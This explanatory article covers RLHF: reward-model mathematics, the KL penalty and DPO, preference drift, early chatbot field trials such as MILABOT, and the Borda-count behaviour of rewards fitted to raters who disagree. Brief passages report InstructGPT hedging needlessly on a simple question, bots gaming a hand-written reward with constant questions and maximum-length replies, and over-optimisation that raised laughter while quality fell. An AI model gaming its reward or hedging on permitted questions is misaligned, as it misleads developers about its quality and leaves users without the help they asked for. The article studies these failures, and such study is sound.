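# Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences in Dialogue: Reward Models, Preference Drift and Whose Preferences Are Encoded

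## How a model of human preferences becomes a chatbot's reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's judgments of its replies. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A network called the reward model learns to predict those choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. They use the method mostly where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can tell a better one from a worse one. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to a combination of economics, philosophy and optimal control (the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal).

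In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert asked two commercial chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and showed their answers side by side. Reply A is in neat rhymed couplets about a fish who swims in circles and finds the world vast. Reply B is looser and rhymes now and then. It mentions a three-second memory and has the fish hoping for fresh flakes or a castle. A rater, someone a developer pays or recruits to judge replies, reads both and picks A.

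### From a choice to a score

Each pick is stored as a preference pair, which consists of the conversation, the chosen reply and the rejected one. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, a network that had learned to continue text from the internet, and trained it to imitate answers written by a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt. Nine ranked replies yield 36 preference pairs. Because the pairs overlapped heavily, a reward model trained on them in shuffled order overfitted after a single pass through the data. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

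Rating forms often ask how much better one reply is than another. Anthropic's early work on its Claude chatbots used an eight-point scale that did not allow ties. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, training then discards the strength of the preference, and the reward model receives only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". A slight preference for one reply therefore counts the same in training as a strong one.

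The reward model reads a conversation and a reply and returns one number, r, which should be higher for replies that people like more. To connect these numbers to picks, almost all developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from a 1952 statistics paper:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The reward model sets P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where P(A over B) is the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 for A gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The formula makes the strong assumption that the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and not on who the rater is.

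Fitting the reward model means adjusting its internal weights until it predicts the recorded picks as well as it can. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is the average over all preference pairs of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the chosen reply has a comfortable lead and large when the reward model has the order wrong.

Suppose 100 raters judge the goldfish poems and 60 prefer A. The loss over those votes is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, so σ(r(A) − r(B)) must be 0.6, which makes the gap r(A) − r(B) equal to ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The average loss per vote is 0.693 at a gap of 0 and 0.673 at a gap of 0.41. It rises to 0.713 at a gap of 1 because the larger gap increases the loss on the 40 votes for B.

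The fitted gap is 0.41 whether the 40 votes come from rater disagreement, where 60 people always like rhymed couplets and 40 never do, or from within-rater inconsistency, where all 100 waver and each would pick A six times in ten. With more than two replies, if every pair is compared equally often, the scores rank the replies in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average share of wins.

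Real datasets rarely contain 100 votes on the same pair of responses. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of InstructGPT's comparisons, so if contractors split 60/40 over neat rhymes, the split could only be seen across many different poems, each judged once.

Only the differences between the reward model's scores have meaning. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to the goldfish request leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point. They shifted the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. For the same reason, comparing poems with poems and tax answers with tax answers cannot settle whether a given poem deserves a higher score than a given tax answer.

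### From a score to a trained chatbot

A developer with such a scoring network can use it without touching the chatbot at all: let the chatbot write several replies, score them, and send the user the best. In that role it is a response-selection network, and chatbots had those before they had RLHF. RLHF goes further and changes how likely the chatbot is to write each reply in the first place. The chatbot in training goes by the name of policy, a rule that gives each possible reply y to a conversation x a probability, π(y|x). Training looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

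E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the replies that the policy writes across the training conversations. π_ref is the policy at the start of this training, usually a model already trained to imitate written answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over replies drawn from the trained policy, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. The whole second term is called the KL penalty.

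*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalising a policy that drifts too far from its starting model. The reward model is accurate only on replies resembling those it trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The penalty is also the standard guard against over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while people's real approval falls.

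Even with the KL penalty, InstructGPT's training made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Raising the penalty's weight, β, cut the reward considerably and still did not fully restore the reading results. The team therefore added a third term to the objective, which rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary text.

The policy that maximises the two-term objective has a simple form, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

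π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π* is the best policy. Each reply's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), so high scores raise it, and a smaller β strengthens the effect. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real text has far too many possible replies to compute this sum, so developers approximate the best policy by sampling replies, scoring them and adjusting the policy, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

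In the two-poem example, how much of the minority's preference survives training depends on β, a setting the raters never see. If the starting policy writes A and B equally often, the odds of A against B after training are exp(0.41/β). At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the policy writes A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With the same votes and reward model but β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the policy writes A about 98% of the time. Although 40% of raters preferred B, the looser poem, a user who asks for a goldfish poem will then get B only about once in 60 requests.

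The result also depends on the starting policy. If it writes A only 10% of the time, the same two values of β raise that to 14% and about 86%. A reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however much raters might have liked it.

Rafailov and colleagues also inverted the formula to find the scores for which a given policy would be best. The score r(x, y) equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the conversation. That term cancels when one reply's score is subtracted from the other's, so the log-ratio term can replace r in the Bradley–Terry loss. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling of new replies during training. In their tests on summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did as well as PPO or better. DPO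 makes the same assumption about people. If A gets 60 votes in 100 and the reference policy is equally likely to give either reply, DPO aims at the same 60% and 98%.

### Whose preferences, and as of when

The score r is supposed to represent what people prefer, but "people" could mean at least three groups. Raters produce the data, users talk to the resulting chatbot for their own purposes, and developers write the instructions raters use to judge responses. These groups can disagree even about a goldfish poem. A rater may prefer A for its tidy rhymes, while a user who wants something odd for a birthday card prefers B. The developers' instruction to mark down false statements then counts against B, because its claim about a three-second memory is a myth.

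Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their data reflected a mixture of preferences. The contractors who supplied the preferences were paid and followed written instructions. The researchers wrote those instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, so their own preferences also shaped the data. Users influenced it mainly through the prompts they had sent. Contractors saw the text of a request, but they had to guess what its writer wanted and could not see where the reply would appear. There were also two kinds of user, because many of OpenAI's customers were building products for other people, and a customer may want a chatbot that holds those people's attention for longer than they would like.

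InstructGPT hedged too much, and the researchers suspect this is partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. When they asked the model what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to be sure.

Preference drift is change over time in the judgments that a reward model is meant to predict. A preference pair records a judgment made at a particular time, but developers collect the label once and train on it repeatedly. Lambert lists drift during and after labelling among the reasons why the classical theory of utility, which would justify a single score, describes people poorly. Drift can happen in four ways.

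| What changes | How the goldfish votes might move |
| --- | --- |
| The population | Schoolteachers replace poets among the raters, and A gains votes |
| The instructions | The developer adds a rule against false statements about animals, and the same raters turn away from B |
| A person's own mind | A rater takes up free verse and now picks B |
| The chatbot's influence on people | Users who receive rhymed couplets every day come to expect them, and pick A |

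During InstructGPT's training, contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A reward model trained on the earlier judgments would mispredict some of the later ones, even if the same person made both. Following such changes requires new labels, and Manning's textbook chapter *Alignment through principles* describes their cost as a burden each time a team updates its assistant for a new product or policy area. The users were due to change too. For most of the project, people reached OpenAI's service through a waiting list that had begun with the company's own employees, and a wider public would bring different requests and tastes.

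When the chatbot itself changes users' preferences, it changes the target it is trained toward. InstructGPT's training ended each episode after one reply, so the policy could not increase its reward by changing what a user would like the following week. But if users' preferences have shifted by the time the developer collects new comparison pairs from them, the next reward model learns the shifted preferences, with no sign that they have changed.

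The reward model's scores also become unreliable when the policy starts to write replies unlike those in the preference pairs. From outside, this looks much like a change in raters' preferences, even though every rater would judge the old pairs as before. Developers therefore prefer to collect pairs "on-policy", from replies written by the current model or a closely related one. Lambert mentions 14 stages of collection for Llama 2, a language model from Meta.

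A developer could distinguish preference drift from failure on unfamiliar replies by showing the old pairs again, under the current instructions, to the people whose judgments the reward model is meant to predict. If their choices have changed by more than repeated judgments normally vary, preferences have drifted. If their choices are stable and the reward model still fails on new replies, the problem is unfamiliar replies. Collecting new labels on new replies fixes both problems but doesn't show which one caused the errors. The KL penalty helps with unfamiliar replies but not with preference drift.

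### Preference-based rewards in 2026

Developers now use several other kinds of reward alongside human preferences. In mathematics and programming, they can often use an automatic check, such as a known answer or a test that the code must pass. Even a poem can have a checkable part. Lambert adds to the goldfish request a requirement that every sentence start with the letter g, which a short program can verify. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the trade-off. Preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. Some recent systems combine the two. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a developer may want to reward style or length as well as correctness, and the developer must still decide by how much.

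Where no check exists, another language model can replace the human rater, sometimes judging by a written list of principles called a constitution. Lambert reports in *Lecture 7* that such AI feedback became the default. Cost is an obvious reason, since one human preference costs roughly $1 to $10 or more and one from a language model costs less than a cent. Leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some recent research finds it best to send the hard cases to people and most of the rest to a model. Lambert also cites a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are the reverse. But a pool of raters can still differ consistently from the users whose preferences it is meant to represent, and collecting more labels from that pool would average out the noise without removing this bias.

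Rubrics are the other major recent addition. A rubric lists criteria for a good reply to a particular request. A language model scores the reply on each criterion, and the scores add up to a reward. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric includes "exactly five distinct artifacts" as a hard rule and engaging language as a softer principle. Whether language is engaging is still a matter of judgment, and the rubric's author and the scoring model now make that judgment.

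*JudgmentBench* (2026) treats rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of feedback for tasks without automatic checks, and cites reports that training policies with rubrics worked better for instruction following than using preference-trained reward models. The two have been hard to compare directly in expert fields because few datasets contain both kinds of judgment from the same experts on the same tasks.

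Company reports suggest that developers now use rubrics to build production models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data preparation of four Chinese model families: Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include expressiveness and creativity. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model, a language model that produces its judgment as text. Developers often document these practices only in part, and the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public.

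## Field trials of response-selection networks, 2017 to 2020

In the late 2010s, before RLHF reached commercial chatbots, a few university teams trained networks on human judgments to choose among replies generated by other programs. The Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms tested such response-selection networks in MILABOT, its entry in the Alexa Prize, a competition Amazon announced in 2016. Entrants built a "socialbot" that could chat about films, sport or politics through Amazon's Echo speakers, and users could score each conversation from 1 to 5 afterwards. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT.

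### MILABOT's raters and their adjusted labels

MILABOT had 22 response models, ranging from hand-written templates to networks that retrieved comments from Reddit and the Washington Post. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the candidate replies included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", a fact about the names for male and female rabbits, and "bye doggie". A few replies, such as the answer to "What is your name?", took priority over all others. Otherwise, a response-selection network scored the candidates, and the system picked one, usually the one with the highest score.

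To train the network, the team hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Raters saw up to four recent utterances from a real conversation with an early version of the bot and rated each of four candidate replies from 1 (inappropriate or senseless) to 5 (excellent). The team collected 199,678 labels. It asked only about overall appropriateness because raters agree poorly on narrower questions such as topical relevance. Even on overall appropriateness, raters tend to reach only fair agreement, and they differ most when the context is short and ambiguous or the reply only partly fits. Limiting the context to four utterances made the raters' work easier, but it probably made more of the conversations ambiguous.

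The researchers then changed some of the labels before training. After reading them, they decided that raters had been too generous to generic replies. A reply such as "OK, but can you elaborate a bit?" becomes tiresome when repeated, but a rater who judges a single turn doesn't see the repetition. So for four response models that mostly produced such replies, the team turned every 5 into a 4. It also took one point off any reply made up entirely of very common words, and capped the labels of a film-information model at 2 because that model had a bug during the labelling. The changes to generic replies may well have been sensible, but they replaced the raters' judgments of single replies with the designers' view of what makes a good conversation, and the team used the altered labels in training as if raters had given them.

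The network has five layers. The first takes in 1,458 features of the conversation and the candidate reply, such as whether they share words, and the next two compress these to 500 and then 20 numbers. The fourth gives a probability for each of the five labels. The fifth combines them into one score by weighting each label's value by its probability, so a reply with equal chances of a 3 or a 4 scores 3.5. On labels held back from training, the network's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.40. Raters had labelled about 46% of the replies it picked as "poor" or "very poor".

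### How the scorer became a reward

Picking the best reply to each message can still produce a bad conversation. Serban and colleagues give the example of a user who asks to talk about politics. A joke may please the user for one turn, but the bot may then be unable to debate. A short news item may please the user less at first but lead to factual questions that the bot can answer. Training the bot to improve the whole conversation required a reward at every turn and a way to test replies without sending bad ones to thousands of users.

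Yu and colleagues had already trained a policy in 2016 by simulating conversations with a rule-based chatbot, using a reward learned from crowdworkers' judgments. MILABOT's simulation drew on the bot's own recorded conversations.

1. The simulation starts in an abstract state. The state records only the type of the user's last message (one of ten, such as a greeting or a request), its sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and whether it was generic, which makes 60 possible states.
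2. The simulation draws at random a recorded conversation whose last message fits the state.
3. The policy, which here is a rule for picking among the candidates, chooses a reply.
4. The network trained on the raters' labels gives its five probabilities for that reply. The reward is the average label, with "very poor" now counting as −2, "poor" as −1, "acceptable" as 0, "good" as 1 and "excellent" as 2.
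5. The simulation draws one label from the same five probabilities. Three small networks, trained on 499,757 transitions between states, use that label, the conversation and the reply to predict the next state, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Suppose the network gives a reply probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30%, 35% and 15% for the labels 1 to 5. The reply gets 3.4 when the network is used as a scorer and 0.4 when it is used as a reward. The reward is always the score minus 3, so both rank the candidate replies to any one message identically. Subtracting 3 matters over a conversation, where rewards add up and every reply that scores below "acceptable" lowers the total.

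The team trained the policy with Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow if the bot sends a given reply and then continues as well as it can. Each future reward is multiplied by a factor γ for every turn of delay. The team tried values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so even at 0.5 a reward three turns ahead counted for an eighth of an immediate one. The policy began as a copy of the network trained on raters' labels, and Q-learning adjusted only the weights that feed its final score. The simulation used users' recorded behaviour to determine what happened next and the raters' labels, as amended by the team, to determine whether it was good.

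On that measure, the new policy averaged −0.15 a turn over 500 simulated conversations, the same as the network it started from, which by construction picks the reply with the highest immediate reward. But the new policy often sent a fact or a new question where the older network would have sent a generic line from a template. Serban and colleagues call the new policy more tolerant of risk, since a specific reply can engage the user or derail the conversation.

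### A second reward model, fitted to users' scores

The team wanted high scores from Alexa users, but it wasn't clear that the raters' labels predicted those scores. So the team fitted a second reward model to 4,340 conversations that users had scored. It was much simpler, an average of five linear regressions on 23 features. Every reply in a conversation had the same target, the user's final score, so an excellent reply counted as a bad one if the conversation got a low score.

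On conversations held back from training, the second model's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with users' scores. Its average squared error was 0.96, against 0.99 for always guessing the mean. Serban and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset and the many other influences on a score, including speech-recognition errors, the user's mood and whether the user was a child. The raters' opinions still affected the second model because it took the first network's label probabilities as inputs, so part of what it learned from users was how much weight to give the raters.

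Users could close the application without giving a score, and the team excluded those conversations from the reward model's training data. Serban and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces a significant bias, because those users had probably found the bot very poor or had wanted games and quizzes. They compare the problem to a medical study in which some patients' outcomes are never observed. A reward model trained on the remaining conversations learns the preferences of users who stay long enough to be asked for a score.

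### Three live comparisons

Between 29 July and 21 August 2017, the team ran three live trials, assigning users to policies at random. It discarded scores from returning users because their earlier conversations could have influenced their scores.

The first trial compared six policies. One, called REINFORCE after its training algorithm, learned directly from users' scores in recorded conversations, raising the probability of a reply most when its conversation had scored well. Two others used the second reward model. The simplest was a fixed rule that took an answer from Amazon's question-answering service if there was one and a template reply otherwise. All the learned policies started from the network trained on raters' labels. The table gives average user scores with 95% confidence intervals.

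| Policy | Further training | Trial 1, 29 July–6 August | Trial 2, 6–15 August | Trial 3, 15–21 August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Raters' labels as reward, in simulation | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |
| REINFORCE | Users' scores | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |
| REINFORCE with second reward model | Predicted users' scores | 2.84 ± 0.23 | | |
| Rater-trained network | None | 2.80 ± 0.21 | | |
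| Rater-trained network with second reward model | Predicted users' scores | 2.74 ± 0.21 | | |
| Fixed rule | Not applicable | 2.86 ± 0.22 | | |

Q-learning had the highest average score in the first trial, at 3.15, with about 200 ratings per policy. This was above the semi-final average of 2.92 for all teams but below the finalists' 3.31. Serban and colleagues report that its lead over the other five policies was significant at the 95% level, but they used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. The evidence that Q-learning was the best policy is fairly weak, because a two-tailed test calculated from the published intervals gives p-values of about 0.05 and 0.06 against the two closest policies, before any correction for making five comparisons.

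The team ran the two most promising policies against each other twice more. REINFORCE led the second trial by 3.06 to 2.92, and Q-learning led the third by 3.06 to 3.03. Neither difference was significant. The 2017 report gives inconsistent figures for the size of the second trial. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) gives about 600 ratings per policy, which is consistent with the width of the confidence intervals.

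Serban and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to a change in who was using the bot, which would be a form of preference drift. The first trial fell in the American summer holidays, when more children were at home. By the second, schools were starting to reopen, and many users had used other teams' bots and come to expect more. They suggest that adults have less patience with a policy that takes risks. There is some evidence that age mattered. Many transcripts looked like the speech of children or teenagers. In the first trial, conversations that the two leading policies opened with animals, food or films scored 3.17 on average, against 2.91 for those opened with news or politics.

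The third trial does not fit this account well. It fell entirely within the new school year, so even fewer children should have been talking to the bot, yet Q-learning again matched REINFORCE. Higher expectations should also have lowered both policies' scores, but REINFORCE's score rose from 2.86 to 3.06 between the first two trials, perhaps partly because the team made small improvements in between. Another suggestion, that users had grown tired of REINFORCE's bland replies, is hard to reconcile with the decision to discard returning users' scores.

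As an alternative explanation, Serban and colleagues suggest that the trials were too small to show which policy was better. Users' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5. With that much variation, a trial would need roughly 1,800 ratings per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.14, about three times as many as the second trial had.

The gap between the two policies shifted by 0.43 from the first trial to the second. Based on the published intervals, a shift that large would have a probability of only about 1% if chance were the only cause. But Q-learning entered the second trial as the best of six, and the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Averaged over all three trials and weighted by precision, the two policies were almost exactly level. Low statistical power is therefore the safer explanation, though a change in users may have contributed.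 The team could have checked for such a change if it had recorded whether each speaker was an adult.

### Votes and picks in a second competition

Some of the same researchers also built a text chatbot for ConvAI, a 2017 competition in which people discussed a news paragraph and could vote individual messages up or down. In *The RLLChatbot*, Gontier, Sinha and colleagues (2018) trained a response-selection network on 8,902 voted messages. It predicted held-out votes with 64% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

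Like the MILABOT team, they left out cases without a judgment, but for a different reason. They attributed missing votes to laziness and assumed that users were as likely to have enjoyed those messages as not. If so, leaving them out does little harm. But if missing judgments signal displeasure, as the MILABOT team suspected, leaving them out makes the bot look better than it is. Both teams could be right, since skipping a vote on one message is a much smaller act than leaving a conversation without scoring it.

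After the competition, Gontier and colleagues collected data closer to today's preference pairs. Mechanical Turk raters talked to the bot, saw all its candidate replies at each turn, usually eight, and chose the one they wanted to answer. The best classifier trained on these choices correctly predicted 39.2% of new ones. Networks trained with Q-learning managed at most 24.6%, and only with the help of hand-written selection rules. Without those rules, their top-scoring candidate matched the rater's choice less than 17% of the time, slightly worse than random picking. The test favoured the classifiers because they were trained to predict these choices, whereas Q-learning estimates how the rest of the conversation will go. The test was also offline, so it did not show which network would have produced better conversations.

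### Rewards from laughter, sentiment and conversation length

Scores and votes are available only when people bother to give them. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, tried to infer approval from the conversation itself. They put more than 40 chatbots on a website, stored 14,232 exchanges between people and bots, and trained new bots on this fixed batch. The new bots composed their own replies word by word from a vocabulary of 20,000.

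The reward was a formula that the researchers wrote themselves, with seven signals of roughly equal weight. Five measured the user's side of the conversation or its length:

- positive sentiment in the user's messages
- a shift from negative to positive sentiment
- laughter, counted as occurrences of "ha"
- the number of words the user typed
- the number of turns

The other two rewards were for staying close in meaning to the user's message and for asking questions. The researchers measured sentiment with a network trained to predict emojis in tweets. They decided how positive each of the 64 emojis was, and so which user reactions counted as approval.

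Learning from a fixed batch lets researchers check a bot before releasing it to the public, but it makes Q-learning unreliable. The method favours whichever next word has the highest estimated value, and the estimates for words that rarely appear in the batch are little better than guesses. An overestimate draws the policy towards a bad reply, and the error goes uncorrected because the policy never tries that reply on a real person during training.

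Jaques and colleagues dealt with this mainly through the same KL penalty as in RLHF, with β in effect set to 2. Here the penalty also steered the policy away from unlikely wording, for which the value estimates were least reliable. They also computed each value estimate several times with random parts of the network switched off and used the lowest result, which reduced the estimates for replies whose value was uncertain.

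Without the penalty, the policy exploited the formula by asking a question in every turn and making every reply the maximum length, with lines such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the bots wrote more ordinary sentences and became noticeably polite and cheerful.

The team tested the bots with 90 Mechanical Turk raters, who chatted with each for at least three turns and rated it on five seven-point scales, for a maximum total of 35. The best bot with a KL penalty scored 14.67, compared with 11.91 for plain Q-learning. The team acknowledged in a footnote that training had not improved quality ratings over the original language model. The follow-up paper, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), reports that the original model had scored 18.59, so the penalty reduced the damage from training but did not prevent it.

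For the follow-up, the team enlarged the batch to 45,179 exchanges, after filtering out profanity and invalid messages so that the bots wouldn't learn from them. It also compared 30 candidate signals with people's upvotes and downvotes, and kept eight that tracked the votes. Conversation length did not. MILABOT's first trial had already given reason to doubt length as a signal, because REINFORCE produced longer conversations than Q-learning (about 38 messages against 30) but lower scores. Serban and colleagues suspected that some users were repeating themselves in the hope of a better answer.

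The better-chosen signals did not solve the problem. A group of 80 new raters gave the original language model a score of 16.03, the best bot with a KL penalty 12.18 and plain Q-learning 8.70. Yet the bots trained with the penalty drew more laughter and positive sentiment from the raters than the original model, which makes this a small case of over-optimisation. Ratings differed most on diversity. The trained bots repeated themselves, and Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small batch had confined them to a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards.

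The two studies also trained bots on one signal at a time. In 2019, the bot rewarded for users' positive sentiment scored 15.40 and the bot rewarded for explicit votes scored 13.00. The researchers concluded that implicit signals work better because people rarely vote. In the main 2020 comparison, the two scored about the same, 14.40 for sentiment and 14.53 for votes. A bot rewarded for not repeating itself, a signal that uses no human reaction, had the highest total, 15.48. Each total has a margin of about ±2, so these results don't show whether implicit signals carry people's preferences better than votes do. Developers of deployed assistants later returned to user reactions with far more data.

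### Identifying whose preferences the bots learned

In MILABOT's trials, Q-learning's reward came from raters' labels and REINFORCE's from users' scores. Comparing the two policies doesn't isolate the effect of whose judgments were used, because they also used different algorithms, only one of them trained in simulation, and both started from the rater-trained network. It is more informative to compare that network before and after the team adjusted it to predict users' scores. The bot's average score was 2.80 before the adjustment and 2.74 after. Allowing for sampling error, learning from users could have lowered the score by 0.36 points or raised it by 0.24. A trial could isolate the effect by changing only whose judgments went into training, but it would need many more ratings.

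Missing scores affect the live results as well as the training data. Random assignment balances the groups of people who start conversations, but the average covers only those who give a score. Suppose 100 people talk to a bot, 20 of them would give it a 1, and the other 80 would average 3.25. If all 100 give a score, the bot gets 2.80. If the unhappy 20 quit without giving one, it gets 3.25. That 0.45 difference is larger than the gap between any two policies in MILABOT's trials, and a policy's average could rise by that much because it annoyed people enough that they quit.

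Paying people to finish a conversation, as Jaques and colleagues did in their trials, reduces this problem but brings in people who might never have chosen to chat with the bot. The researchers got their data and annotations from online task workers in the United States, and they recommend collecting a more representative set before anyone deploys such a system.

Even if every user had given a score, the average would not show whose tastes a bot suits. MILABOT's scores averaged near 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, which is roughly what would result if users chose each score equally often. Many people liked the bot and many didn't, but the team had no reliable record of who they were. Finding out whose preferences a reward represents would require knowing who gave each score and checking how well the reward predicts each group's scores separately.

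## Mathematics of one reward for raters who disagree

A reward model usually receives a conversation and two replies during training, but no information about who judged them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a judgment but is absent from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income, mood or reading of the instructions. When raters want different things, training has to merge their preferences into one score per reply.

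Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies to the same request A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. In head-to-head comparisons, A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and B beats C unanimously. Yet the trained reward model gives its highest score to B.

### Why the reward follows the Borda count

The fit can reproduce the raters' split exactly when there are only two replies, as in the goldfish example, but usually not when there are three, because two independent score gaps then have to match three win shares. Putting A 0.41 above both B and C would match A's two results, but it would give B and C equal scores even though every rater prefers B to C. Four steps show how the fit balances these mismatches, assuming unlimited votes, equal numbers of votes on every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

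1. Take any reply y and raise its score slightly. For each rival z, the loss changes in proportion to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z), which is the predicted win share minus the observed one.
2. At the lowest point of the loss, these differences add up to zero. The reward model may be wrong about every single contest, but the total of y's predicted win shares is right.
3. Add a contest of y against itself, with a win share of one half both predicted and observed. Every reply now faces the same list of opponents, and y's average win share equals f(r(y)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over every reply z on the list.
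4. The function f increases with t, so a reply with a higher average win share must have a higher score.

The average win share is the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation behind step 2 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result for hidden context.

In the example, A's average win share is 0.6, B's is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 and C's is 0.2. B's fitted score is about 0.3 above A's, and A's is about 1.2 above C's. If the policy starts out equally likely to write any of the three, training with β = 0.1 makes it write B about 95% of the time and A in nearly all other cases. With β = 1, it would write B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%.

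B wins because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable replies over those with strong but narrower support. Critics object that the rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If just over a third of A's supporters falsely ranked C above B, B's win share would fall below 0.6 and A would come first.

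### How the choice of pairs decides the winner

Suppose raters compare A with B ten times as often as they compare either with C. Errors on the A–B pair now dominate the loss, and the fit puts A about 0.3 above B. With β = 0.1, the policy writes A about 96% of the time, although no rater has changed their mind. A overtakes B once the A–B pair is more than twice as common as each of the other pairs. Such an imbalance can arise unintentionally, for instance if the model that generates replies for comparison writes A and B much more often than C.

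How often each pair is shown affects the fitted scores here because no set of Bradley–Terry scores matches all three pairs, and the model fits the rarer pairs less accurately. If one set did describe these raters, showing a pair more often would only make the estimate of its gap more precise.

Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and that the number of paraphrases depends more on the sampling than on human preferences. Suppose the comparison set contains four paraphrases of B and raters split evenly among them. Each paraphrase then has an average win share of 0.58, and A, still at 0.6, ranks first. One proposed remedy reweights the loss so that extra copies count for less.

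### What comparisons leave out

A vote records which reply a person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and has mostly high-income customers. Most say they would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which spares most users a minor inconvenience but deprives a few of information they may need to afford college.

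Following the majority would not always fix this, and the Borda count can also disagree with the majority. In another of their examples, 60% of people value reply A at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everyone values C at 2. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. In every pair, most people prefer the reply with the higher average, but B has the highest Borda count.

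Collecting more votes between two replies cannot always show which one is better on average. Suppose reply A is worth 0 to everyone, while reply B is worth 3 to half of people and −1 to the other half, so B is better on average. If B is instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, it is worse on average. Both cases produce a 50/50 vote, so no method that uses only the votes can get both right.

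### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B is the chance that a random draw from A's curve exceeds one from B's:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

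Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the standardised gap into a probability. A second version spreads the probability over ten fixed score levels. In both versions, a wide range of scores suggests that something missing from the input affects people's judgments of that reply.

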